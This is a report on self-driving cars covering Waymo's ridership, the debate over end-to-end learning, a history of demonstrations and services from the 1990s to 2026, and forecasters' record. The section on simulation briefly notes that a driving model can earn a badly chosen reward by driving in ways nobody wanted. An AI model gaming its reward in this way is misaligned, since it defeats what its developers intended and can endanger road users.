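Waymo's dated target for rides allows another test. Tekedra Mawakana, its other co-chief executive, said in February 2026 that success for the year would mean one million paid rides a week by December (Burnett, 2026, *Waymo’s metric for 2026 success*). Rides grew from 150,000 to 500,000 a week in the 14 months to March, doubling about every eight months. At that rate, they would reach a million around the end of November, in line with the target.

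Waymo was still reporting 500,000 weekly rides in May, according to the Miami Herald, and "over half a million" in mid-November. Alphabet gave no weekly figure with its results in July or October. In late November, FutureSearch estimated that the number was between 550,000 and 700,000 and considered it highly unlikely to reach one million by the end of the year. Even the high estimate implies 40% growth in eight months, compared with 100% under the earlier trend.

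The driving does not seem to have become worse over that period. In California, where Waymo provides most of its rides, Hubbard found that collisions per million miles fell in the third quarter to their lowest level in seven quarters. Rides fell by 3% from the previous quarter while miles rose by 18%. Most of the extra miles were empty, which raised the share driven without a passenger from 41.1% to nearly half. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been driving in areas Waymo was preparing to open, or that the summer's freeway pause may have left them badly distributed. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, but none of them would mean that the cars had become worse at driving.

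Ridership also depends on how much money a company can raise. Alphabet supplied roughly $13 billion of Waymo's $16 billion funding round in February, and in October Waymo took out its first loan, for $5 billion. Waymo reportedly wants to grow its fleet from about 4,000 cars in October to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). A developer with equally good software but no such backing would add riders much more slowly.

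Regulators can speed up growth or stop it. In August, California allowed Waymo to expand from five counties to 18, but a November order barred it from freeways. The state will lift that order when Waymo provides enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Popa gives no date for that, and we can't estimate one from Waymo's ridership figures.

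## The case that end-to-end learning shortens the road to deployment

Any estimate based on Waymo's history assumes that newcomers will have to repeat it. Tesla, the British company Wayve and Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, reject that assumption. Their executives argue that the older approach relied on separately engineered parts, detailed maps and extensive work in each new place. They say a single model trained on enough varied driving would learn general driving skills, and could then move to a new city or vehicle with little extra effort.

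Alex Kendall founded Wayve in 2017 on this idea. In an autumn 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he called the older approach AV 1.0 and his own AV 2.0. He admitted that the contrast had blurred, because every serious developer now uses deep learning somewhere. But the older systems still had hand-designed interfaces between their parts, high-definition maps and, often, a lot of hardware.

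The interfaces between modules matter because they limit what a network can learn. Suppose one module finds objects in the camera images and passes only their sizes and positions to a second module, which plans the car's path. The planner then cannot tell a rock from a plastic bag of the same size, however long engineers train it. In an end-to-end model, the training algorithm works backwards from a bad steering decision and adjusts every layer that contributed to it, including the layers that read the cameras. Elluswamy, who now runs Tesla's AI software, wrote in October 2025 that in Tesla's network these calculated adjustments, called gradients, "flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". He also argued, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, that such a network can learn subtle judgments, such as whether to drive around a puddle.

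### Imitation, practice and compression

Training usually starts with imitation, where the model learns to copy recorded human drivers. A small steering error has no consequences in training, because the next frame comes from the human's drive, with the car back in the middle of its lane. On the road, the same error moves the car slightly towards the kerb. Careful drivers are rarely in that position, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from it. The model is then more likely to make another error and drift further.

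We can work out how bad this could get. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and the model makes a mistake with probability at most ε at each one while it remains in familiar situations. In the worst case, its first mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the drive. A mistake at the first decision then leads to T wrong decisions, a mistake at the second leads to T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong decisions is at most

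ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the length of the drive. A model that always recovered immediately would make only about εT wrong decisions. The table assumes that ε is one in 10,000 and that the car makes ten decisions a second.

| Length of drive | Decisions | Expected wrong decisions, immediate recovery | Upper limit, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
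| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 0.1 | 50 |

Both models have about a 90% chance of getting through the 100 seconds without a mistake. A clean demonstration therefore doesn't show whether the car can recover from one, which is the only difference between the models.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy in 2011. They let the model act, recorded the situations it reached, had an expert supply the right action for each one, and added these examples to the training data. They then repeated the process. If the model has an error rate of ε in the situations its own driving produces, and each error leads to at most k wrong decisions, the total is at most about kεT, which again grows in proportion to the length of the drive, T.

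Developers can't safely let a half-trained car drift towards kerbs in traffic, so they use closed-loop simulation. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained an end-to-end driver on its own actions in simulators built from real driving data. One simulator altered recorded images to fit the car's new position. The other used a world model, a network that generates what the car would see next. Wayve's first world model, in 2018, had 100,000 parameters and produced road images of 30 by 3 pixels. Its current one, GAIA, simulates several cameras at once.

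Simulation also allows reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and the algorithm makes those that earn more reward more likely. Dolgov told Collison that imitating human drivers is not enough, and that Waymo needs this kind of practice too. Reinforcement learning requires a realistic simulator and a good definition of reward, because a model can earn a badly chosen reward by driving in ways nobody wanted.

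The resulting models are too large to run fast enough on a car's computer. Developers therefore use distillation, training a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Waymo starts with one large model of how the physical world and driving work and specialises it into three teachers: a driver, a simulator and a critic that judges the driving. Waymo then trains a student from each teacher. Wayve also trains one large model, which Kendall estimates takes more than 99% of the cost, time and effort. Its engineers then adapt the model to each car's sensors and chip.

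Waymo uses nearly all of the newcomers' methods, so the dispute is about whether these methods are enough and whether they lead to driverless operation much sooner.

### How well the driving travels

Wayve has published the most about adapting a driving model to new places. James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports that 500 hours of American data brought its model close to its British performance. Kendall said the move to America took hundreds of hours of data to get within 10% of the company's best performance. The model needed much less data in Germany because it had already learned to drive on the right. Wayve gave journalists rides in Tokyo four months after its first drive there, using a Nissan that was also new to the model.

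Kendall separates safety, smoothness and what he calls utility, which covers navigation, road signs and local rules. He said the first two were almost the same in every country, while utility was harder to transfer. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes Wayve's 90-city tour, which used one model with no detailed maps and no retraining between cities. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the cities and only sparse data from partners for another 47%. The tour included more than 10,000 hours of driving, all supervised.

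Waabi has made stronger claims. Waabi (2026) announced in June that software trained to drive a Peterbilt truck had driven a Volvo with different sensors and controls, without any new real or simulated data. In September it reported a 300-mile run on a route its software had never practised. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, said the truck had needed "no interventions for the entirety", according to MATR's *This Canadian Robotrucker Says Its AI Now Drives Highways Without Advance Training* (2026). The run is impressive, but a truck that needed help once every 1,000 miles on average would complete a run of that length without help about three times in four.

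These results mostly show how little performance a model loses when it moves to a new place, not how well it performed at home. A car that needed help every 1,000 miles at home and every 900 miles abroad would have transferred very well, but it would not be ready to drive alone in either place. Once the car was reliable enough at home, good transfer would become extremely valuable, because its developer could open in many cities at about the same time.

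Academic results are less encouraging about moving a driving policy to a new city without preparation. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston and then tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its goal in 42% of the test scenarios. Copies of the policy then practised together in a simulator built from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density. Each car gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, and the training also penalised the policy for straying too far from its original, human-like driving. Success rose to more than 90%, without any recordings of drivers in Singapore.

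This experiment supports both sides. The policy did badly in an unfamiliar city at first, but simulation fixed much of the problem with little effort, which suggests that developers can now enter new cities faster. The method also needed a map. The scenarios lasted only nine seconds, so even 90% is far below what a taxi service would need, and the policy learned from much less data than Wayve's. Wang and colleagues read Wayve's results as evidence that large models transfer directly to cities similar to their training data but still need new recordings for very different ones. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) says more bluntly that current driving models "degrade sharply in new domains" because signs, rules and driving habits differ.

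### Waymo's reply

Dolgov told Collison that it has become easy to get started. A developer can take a vision-language model, which already connects images to words, and fine-tune it to output a path for the car instead of text, as Waymo did in a research project called EMMA. Dolgov found it mind-blowing that the resulting system drove "pretty darn well" in ordinary conditions, but he said it was still "orders of magnitude away" from what driverless operation requires. He thought it might be enough for a driver-assistance product.

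He also calls Waymo's own system end-to-end, because gradients pass through all of it. Waymo adds explicit information about things that engineers know matter, such as objects, roads, signs and speed limits. This lets Waymo simulate traffic without generating every pixel, check the car's plans while it drives and define good driving more precisely for the critic. He described a car that slowed for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, had picked up faint reflections of the person's feet from under the bus. He thinks this would be very difficult to match with a system that only imitated human driving. But the example supports using lidar at least as strongly as it supports Waymo's approach, and developers could also give lidar to a purely end-to-end model.

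In August 2026 Waymo published ten lessons from more than 200 million driverless miles. Wayve would accept many of them. Waymo found that a few large models work better than many small ones, and that it needs closed-loop simulation. It uses an automated critic to find bad driving, and it continuously collects those cases, retrains its models and validates them again. Vision-language models help its cars interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but they are too slow and have too little spatial awareness to control the car. Waymo decides when to deploy using human judgment and a formal safety process as well as measurements.

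Waymo and its rivals disagree about the other four lessons. The first is that cars need cameras, lidar and radar, because each works in conditions where another fails. Thirumalai told Axios that AI cannot make sense of what it cannot see, which Axios took as a jab at Tesla's reliance on cameras. Wayve is closer to Waymo on this. Kendall believes that cameras alone are enough for human-level driving, but he wants radar and lidar to prevent accidents that a human could not. He put the cost of a suitable set of mass-produced sensors at under $2,000.

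Waymo and Wayve also disagree about maps. Waymo's cars use detailed maps as a kind of memory, which helps in poor visibility and leaves more computing power for things that have changed. The company also says maps speed up validation, so that it can offer driverless rides from the first trip. Wayve considers driving without them one of its main advantages.

Waymo also considers it non-negotiable to have a separate onboard system that checks every path the driving model proposes and can block any that would break physical limits or traffic laws, or risk a collision. Thirumalai argues that this is necessary because even the best models hallucinate, and passengers in a car can't just refresh the page. Kendall thinks that combining rules with an end-to-end model often produces "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost. But he also said that Wayve has to design its system to be safe and can't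 simply add data and hope that hallucinations go away. Waymo's checking system is also based on AI, so the two companies' approaches differ less than they first appear to. Waymo's safeguards also failed to keep its cars out of the freeway closure on US 101.

Thirumalai's claim that purely end-to-end systems missed Waymo's safety bar is the most important one in this dispute, and Waymo has more experience to judge it than anyone else. But neither the post nor the interview gives failure rates for the systems Waymo rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether they missed the bar by a factor of two or a thousand, or whether a model trained on more data would meet it.

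### Can driver assistance grow into driverless operation?

The last of Waymo's lessons is that there is no substitute for driverless miles. It calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit". Dolgov describes driver assistance and driverless operation as "fundamentally two different problems". He accepts that work on one helps with the other and doesn't rule out getting from the first to the second, but thinks the hardest parts of driverless operation are very different. Waymo adds that human supervisors can unconsciously prevent situations that would have caused trouble. If a safety driver brakes early, for example, nobody sees what the car would have done.

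Wayve plans to use one approach for both. Kendall expects carmakers to start with driver assistance, then let drivers take their eyes off the road, and eventually offer driverless taxis. He points out that manufacturers build 90 million cars a year, and that many now come with suitable cameras, radar and chips. If a million of them each drove 10,000 miles a year using driver assistance, they would cover ten billion miles a year, nearly 50 times the early 2026 rate of Waymo's fleet. If the system had the 1,000 rare faults of System B in the earlier example, the fleet would run into each of them about 10,000 times a year.

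This is the best argument for starting with driver assistance. But encountering a fault only helps if engineers can find it in the data. Takeovers by car owners are an even rougher guide than disengagements in testing, because owners also take over when they are in a hurry or want a different lane. Waymo's driverless cars drive far fewer miles, but each failure is easier to interpret because nobody intervened.

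Waymo has a stake in the answer because demanding standards would protect its head start, and its rivals have as much at stake. Tesla has sold many cars that rely on cameras, and a software update could not make them driverless if driverless operation required lidar. Wayve (2026) announced in February that it had raised $1.2 billion at a valuation of $8.6 billion, and its business depends on selling much the same model to many carmakers. Waabi raised up to $1 billion in January and agreed to put its software in 25,000 robotaxis for Uber (Kahn, 2026, *Waabi raises up to $1 billion and partners with Uber*).

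### Where the predictions differ

If end-to-end learning removes most of the old delay, newcomers should be able to take the human out of their vehicles sooner than Waymo did, but so far they haven't clearly done so. Waymo took eight years to do it. Wayve is nine years old, and it still had a licensed driver at the wheel when it began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026. The one-year trial allows up to 15 cars (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). Counting from a company's founding is somewhat unfair, though, because Kendall says that carmakers have only had the right chips and software for a couple of years. Wayve also had much less money in its early years.

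Waabi, founded in 2021, might still beat Waymo's eight years, but it has missed its own dates. Urtasun once planned to deploy fully driverless trucks by the end of 2025 (FreightWaves, *Waabi CEO sees success in simulation*). By late 2025 Waabi aimed to have its software ready for driverless operation by the end of the year. She told BetaKit that an observer would stay in the cab until a truck with fully redundant hardware was available (*Waabi’s self-driving system now powers Volvo’s new autonomous truck*). In September 2026 Waabi's chief operating officer, Lior Ron, said the system was ready "today" but that Volvo still had to finish validating the truck (*Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment*, 2026). He expected deployment in Texas by early 2027. On 2 December Waabi announced that its trucks were already delivering materials to a data centre site in West Texas.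 *Waabi’s autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in Texas* (2026) leaves it unclear whether an observer was still on board.

Some of this delay was for hardware, and no driving model can shorten that part. Better learning can remove one cause of delay, but a company may still have to wait for brakes, steering and validation. Aurora, an older rival that favours a hybrid of learned models and engineered constraints, has launched its second generation of driverless trucks. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, writes that Aurora's autonomous vehicles had driven 440,000 miles by June and that one freight carrier had agreed to buy 500 trucks. Aurora may be ahead more because it started earlier than because of its method.

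The two sides also disagree about how quickly a company can expand after its first driverless ride. Wayve's view implies that a company could go from one city to ten within a year or two, without detailed maps and with only small amounts of local data. Waymo's view implies that a newcomer would start in a small, easy area, as Waymo did in Chandler, and then take years to expand, finding along the way that it needed more sensors, maps or separate checks. Only a newcomer's expansion could settle this, because Waymo had worked for more than 15 years before it could open four cities in a day.

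The sides disagree most sharply about driver assistance. Wayve and Tesla expect to improve a supervised system until it no longer needs supervision. Waymo expects that they will have to build something different for driverless operation. Strong evidence against Waymo's view would be a mass-produced car that started with driver assistance, became driverless mainly through software updates, and had a crash rate no higher than Waymo's. Tesla's record with nobody at the wheel is more direct evidence on this question than any supervised tour.

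London will be a partial test. Waymo said in March that it planned to start operating there in 2026, while Wayve has collected data in London for years. If Wayve removes the driver there before Waymo does, it will show that a newcomer with local experience can catch up. It will be weaker evidence of general driving ability than removing the driver in a city where Wayve has no data.

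## How long past self-driving demonstrations took to become services

Wayve and Tesla expect to shorten the delay between demonstration and driverless service, but past delays are hard to measure. Engineers have shown cars driving themselves on public roads since the early 1990s, and Waymo opened the first driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. The delay was either three years or about 25 years, depending on which demonstration one counts from.

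### Long drives in 1994 and 1995

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, built vehicles that steered by camera and worked with Daimler-Benz under PROMETHEUS, a European research programme. Dickmanns (2021), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, recalls that in 1992 his van became the first road vehicle in the world allowed to be tested in ordinary traffic on any public road. It needed no civil permit because it had military number plates.

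In autumn 1994, two of the project's Mercedes cars carried guests on a three-lane motorway near Paris at up to 130 km/h. The cars stayed in their lane, kept their distance and tracked up to five other vehicles. They changed lanes only after the safety driver had checked the road and switched on the indicator. Dickmanns notes that this worked only in favourable light and surroundings.

In November 1995 one of these cars, VaMP, drove from Munich to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark. It covered more than 1,600 km (1,000 miles) under automatic control, and Dickmanns estimates that it handled about 95% of the distance without human support. On an empty stretch of Autobahn it came close to 180 km/h, while the safety driver watched for obstacles too far away for the cameras to detect. *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* records more than 400 automatic lane changes. The safety driver started each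 one because the car had no view behind it on this trip.

VaMP had particular trouble with roadworks. German road crews mark temporary lanes in yellow and leave the white lines in place, and the car's black-and-white cameras could not tell the two apart. This made the system quit, and the safety driver had to drive through the rest of the roadworks. The longest stretch without an interruption was about 160 km (100 miles).

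Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University had crossed the United States in July of that year in a Pontiac minivan, Navlab 5. According to Jochem's account in *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015), the van steered itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2%, and the team had built the vehicle and its software in about four months for under $20,000. The computer only steered, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake (Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, *No Hands Across America!*). They also took the wheel on new roads without lane markings, in some shadows and when the sun was low (Carnegie Mellon University, *Look, Ma, No Hands*, 2015).

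The share of distance driven automatically is a poor guide to reliability. Pomerleau and Jochem steered for 52 miles. They could have taken over 52 times for a mile each, which is once every 55 miles, or 520 times for a tenth of a mile each, which is once every five and a half miles. In both cases, the car would have steered itself for 98.2% of the distance.

The measure also hides progress. In 2015 the car-parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi from San Francisco to New York, and it drove itself 99% of the way. That percentage was barely higher than 20 years earlier, but the Audi did far more than steer. Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* mentions only two interventions, one in a construction zone and one when the car would not move into a busy lane.

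None of these drives led directly to a driverless service. Daimler lost interest and cut Dickmanns's funding, according to the journalist Dave Roos. Within a few years of their crossing, a company founded by Pomerleau and Jochem was selling a version of their software that warned commercial drivers who were drifting out of their lane.

### The DARPA contests

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, held races for vehicles with no one inside. It offered $1 million for the fastest to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles tried in March 2004, and none got farther than about seven miles. For the October 2005 race, DARPA doubled the prize and set a new course of 132 miles. Five of the 23 starters finished, led by Stanford University's car in just under seven hours, and 21 of the 23 went farther than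 the best vehicle of 2004.

DARPA (2006) describes a difficult course with more than 50 sharp turns, narrow gates and a mountain pass with a sheer drop on one side. The teams saw the route only two hours before the start. But some conditions made the course easier: DARPA had closed the area, staff followed each robot with a remote emergency stop, and there was no moving traffic to avoid.

DARPA collected rare evidence on how well short demonstrations predict later performance. To choose its finalists, it asked each team for a five-minute video of its vehicle, and at least two DARPA technical staff scored each video. It then visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs on a course of about 200 metres. Finally, it tested 43 vehicles on a 2.5-mile course at a California racetrack. DARPA told Congress that scores at all three stages correlated with results in the desert final.

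This is evidence that demonstrations can be informative. But DARPA was comparing teams, not judging whether any of them was ready. Engineers scored the videos against fixed criteria, and the site visits used a standard course, so the teams could not choose everything that the judges saw. The final test came only months later and closely resembled the earlier ones. Even so, a good result in a short test could mislead. Mojavaton, the first vehicle to attempt the racetrack course, completed it but then drove only 23 miles of the 132-mile desert course.

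The 2007 contest, the Urban Challenge, added traffic. DARPA held it on the streets of a former air base in California, where about 30 professional drivers drove other cars. Of 89 teams that applied, 11 reached the final and six finished. Three of the six needed some human intervention to complete the course, according to *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009). According to DARPA, the Cornell University and Massachusetts Institute of Technology robots bumped sides at low speed, and officials stopped a robot truck moments before it entered a building.

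Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won. Its designers had written a system to get it out of trouble, such as a blocked lane or a bug in its own software. Boss used that system 17 times during the final and recovered at the first attempt 14 times. Urmson and colleagues point out that a spectator would generally not have noticed anything wrong, so the crowd saw only about three of the 17 difficulties recorded in the software logs. Those three included two U-turns that Boss made because it wrongly decided that the road ahead was blocked, which added two unnecessary miles.

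Urmson and colleagues acknowledged that the event had no pedestrians, traffic lights, adversarial drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic. They also wrote that nobody yet had adequate methods for checking that such a complex system would behave as intended. Building a better car would not by itself have solved that problem.

The contests brought together people who later built the industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's winning team in 2005, later led the Google project. Dmitri Dolgov, who took part in Stanford's 2007 entry, joined it in 2009. Chris Urmson, Boss's director of technology, worked at Google and later co-founded Aurora. Bryan Salesky, Boss's software lead, co-founded Argo AI. People from one successful demonstration thus went on to work on some programmes that reached the public and others that did not.

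### Google's two goals

The Google project began in 2009 with two targets. One was to drive 100,000 miles on public roads, which X says was meant to prove that a car could drive itself at all. The other was to complete ten 100-mile routes, which included the Golden Gate Bridge, the hairpin bends of Lombard Street in San Francisco, and a boulevard with more than 200 traffic lights. The Rockefeller Foundation reports that the team met both targets in its first 18 months. AP's *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (October 2010) put the total at 140,000 miles, with a backup driver always at the wheel.

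A car could meet the mileage target while needing frequent help. The route target allowed no help, but a team could retry each route until the car completed it. A car that needed help every 50 miles on average would complete a 100-mile route without help about 14% of the time. The team could expect to finish all ten routes after about 74 attempts, or at most 7,400 miles, a small part of the 100,000-mile target. A team could therefore meet both goals with a failure rate hundreds of times too high for a driverless taxi.

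Google then spent a couple of years on freeways. Andrew Chatham, who led its mapping, described freeway driving as following the curve and not hitting the car in front. Around 2013 the team turned to city streets. Google's *The latest chapter for the self-driving car* called a mile of city driving much more complex than a mile of freeway driving.

In October 2016 Dolgov said that Google had solved the first 90% of the problem within two years and had spent most of its time since on the remaining 10%, which included construction zones, cyclists' hand signals and emergency vehicles (Korosec 2016, *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have More Driving Experience Than Any Human*). By then the project's cars had driven two million miles, 90% of them on city streets. His account fits the sceptics' view that most of the work comes after the demonstration.

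Google gave its first driverless ride to a member of the public in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone in a small prototype from a park to a doctor's office in Austin, Texas. X calls it the world's first fully self-driving trip on public roads. Nobody was there to take over, so it was a much stronger demonstration than the ten routes. But it was one passenger on a trip Google had chosen, and a driverless service didn't open to the public for another five years.

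### Chandler

Waymo chose Chandler and neighbouring suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide, regular streets and dry weather, for its first service. It began testing there with nobody at the wheel in 2017. In December 2018 it began charging for rides, but most cars still carried a safety driver. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the general public in an area of about 50 square miles.

This was deployment in the full sense, but on a small scale. Shladover estimated in Scientific American that, by about then, no more than a handful of advanced prototypes had run on public roads without safety drivers. He thought expanding to anything like the whole country would take decades.

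Jochem, one of the field's pioneers, told Lindahl (2026) that five years earlier he would not have trusted a driverless car in a city, because he knew the hard problems that had to be solved. He changed his mind after watching the cars work for several years. His caution was reasonable, because Chandler's streets had none of San Francisco's density, hills or fog. Waymo needed almost three more years to get permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours.

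### Uber and Argo

In September 2016, four years before the service in Chandler, Uber began carrying members of the public in Pittsburgh in test cars that mostly drove themselves, with safety drivers at the wheel. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to other object to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber stopped testing for months and sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020.

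A smooth ride in Pittsburgh could not show passengers how the software would treat a person crossing away from a junction, or how much of the smoothness came from the safety driver. In Tempe, the safety driver was supposed to be the safeguard but was not watching the road.

Argo got further technically. Ford put $1 billion into it in 2017, and Volkswagen later became a major backer. In May 2022 Argo announced that it was running driverless cars in Miami and Austin, carrying its employees. Five months later Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it, and it closed. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off. Ford moved its spending to driver assistance.

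Argo's owners closed it because they decided that the remaining work would cost too much or take too long, so the closure doesn't show that its cars drove badly.

### Cruise

Cruise came closest to matching Waymo. General Motors bought the company in 2016, and in December 2020 it began testing in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides, but only at night and in part of the city. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) credits Cruise with the first regular driverless service in the downtown area of a major city.

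On 10 August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected, and the fire department had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its way. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a downtown street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet before the car stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

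A human driver would almost certainly have known that somebody was under the car. Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, but here it was dangerous because of a combination of events that engineers would struggle to anticipate. Cruise's cars had driven several million miles without anyone at the wheel before the accident. The long-tail argument gives reason to expect rare failures like this one, which any practical demonstration would probably have missed.

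Cruise made matters worse by how it reported the crash to regulators. Staff played officials a video of it the next day. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the footage up to the first stop and learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before a meeting with federal regulators that day. Staff had meant the video to show the dragging and did not describe it aloud, but a poor internet connection may have interrupted playback.

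The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, about 16 months after the company got permission to charge fares. It said the cars endangered the public and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operation nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In November 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors ended its robotaxi programme the next month, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

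Cruise's permits were evidence that regulators thought the service acceptable, but they did not prove that it was ready. Readiness in this case included the company's ability to recognise a bad failure, report it fully and correct it, which people could not have judged by watching the cars drive.

### How long was the delay?

A service counts as comparable in the table if it carried paying members of the public, with nobody at the wheel, on roughly the same kind of road as the demonstration.

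| Demonstration | Date | What was missing | First comparable driverless service | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickmanns's cars near Paris | Autumn 1994 | Human approval for each lane change; operation in poor light | Waymo on freeways, November 2025 | 31 |
| Navlab 5 across America | July 1995 | Control of speed and braking | Waymo on freeways, November 2025 | 30 |
| VaMP, Munich to Odense | November 1995 | Roadworks; a view behind the car; decisions to change lanes | Waymo on freeways, November 2025 | 30 |
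| DARPA desert race | October 2005 | Other traffic | None on desert tracks | No end yet |
| DARPA Urban Challenge | November 2007 | Pedestrians, traffic lights, dense traffic | Waymo in Chandler, October 2020 | 13 |
| Google's ten routes | Mid-2010 | Repeated success with no backup driver | Waymo in Chandler, October 2020 | 10 |
| Mahan's ride in Austin | October 2015 | Large numbers of trips that riders chose | Waymo in Chandler, October 2020 | 5 |
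| Waymo's empty driver's seat in Chandler | 2017 | Access for the general public | Waymo in Chandler, October 2020 | 3 |
| Cruise's empty driver's seat in San Francisco | December 2020 | Access for the general public | Cruise at night, June 2022 | 1.5 |

The delays range from a year and a half to 31 years, and much of the variation comes from which events are chosen as the start and end. The delay for Chandler, for example, can be counted as 3, 5, 10 or 13 years. After Google's ten routes, it took 10 years to get a service in Chandler, 13 to get one covering San Francisco at all hours, and 15 to get one on freeways. All three are fair measures of the delay, because the routes included several kinds of road.

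In 2016 Korosec credited the start-up nuTonomy with beating its rivals to market with a self-driving taxi service in Singapore, though each car had an engineer in it. Counting that as the start of service would cut the delay after Google's routes to six years, but it would also mean counting rides like those Uber was offering in Pittsburgh before the Tempe crash.

The shorter delays for later demonstrations in the last column are not good evidence that the technology has been speeding up. Four rows end with the same event, so they are not independent measurements, and their delays must get shorter as the demonstrations get later. The later demonstrations were also closer to the final product. Going from an empty driver's seat to carrying public riders on the same streets is a much smaller step than going from a car that only steers to one that does all the driving.

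The table omits Uber and Argo because they never opened a driverless service to the public, so its average delay would be too short an estimate for a new programme. Cruise had the shortest delay, and its service lasted 16 months. A short delay can mean that a company solved the problem quickly or that it started service before it had solved enough of it.

The delay can be shorter when the operating domain is narrower. After the Urban Challenge, Boss's developers began work with Caterpillar on automating large mining trucks, and Caterpillar had driverless trucks hauling ore commercially by 2013, six years after the contest. Mines are closed to the public, and their trucks repeat the same few routes. Driverless taxis took another seven years to reach the public.

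### What the history favours

No single delay between demonstration and service fits these cases, and Argo and Cruise closed even though their cars had steadily improved on the road. The cases give some support to the more modest claim that demonstrations show where a technology is heading. The DARPA contests ranked the teams reasonably well, and three of the engineers behind the best cars helped to build what became Waymo.

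These cases are weaker evidence about end-to-end learning, because most of the cars relied on separately engineered parts. But Carnegie Mellon was already testing the idea in 1989, when it ran ALVINN, a neural network that followed lanes, in a converted army ambulance. Jochem recalls that Pomerleau abandoned ALVINN in early 1995 because its training speed and performance were limited, and replaced it with the software used for the cross-country drive. Supporters of end-to-end learning can fairly reply that Pomerleau had a tiny fraction of today's data and computing power. Dolgov's view that a successful service was impossible in 2015 also supports their case, since it implies that better AI removed a real obstacle, though better AI won't necessarily remove the rest.

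The sceptics' best evidence is the trouble self-driving cars have had with roadworks. Roadworks stopped VaMP in 1995 and made Delphi's drivers intervene in 2015. Dolgov listed them as an unsolved problem in 2016, and in 2026 they contributed to the loss of Waymo's freeway service in California. The cars improved greatly over those 31 years, and Waymo's cars handle many roadworks that would have stopped VaMP. Yet Dickmanns's log already showed this weakness in 1995, while guests who rode only on open stretches of motorway would have had no reason to suspect it.

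## How well forecasters predicted self-driving cars

The delay between a demonstration and a comparable service has ranged from a year and a half to three decades, so forecasters had to guess where in that range a new service would fall. Company leaders named years in announcements, experts answered surveys, and others bet money or gave probabilities on forecasting websites. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

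### What company leaders promised

*Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) reviews 23 predictions by industry leaders that Brooks had collected in 2017. Seventeen were due by then, including Audi's promise of a fully autonomous car by 2017, and none had come true. The list in his January 2026 scorecard had 20 entries, 18 of them due, and Brooks could not find any that had happened, even late. He uses a strict definition of self-driving, but Audi's promise would fail under any definition.

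General Motors has the longest record of predictions. At the 1939 World's Fair it promised autonomous vehicles by 1960, and it promised them again at the 1964 fair, according to a list that Brooks takes from Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*. In 2010 the company and its Chinese partner SAIC predicted them for 2030. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have driverless cars in large-scale ride-hailing service by 2021. Argo, which Ford funded to write the software, closed in 2022 without opening a driverless service to the public.

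Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted more vaguely in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Steve Mahan rode alone in one in 2015, but the public could not order a driverless ride until 2020. Whether Brin's prediction came true by 2017 depends on how many people had to be able to take such a ride.

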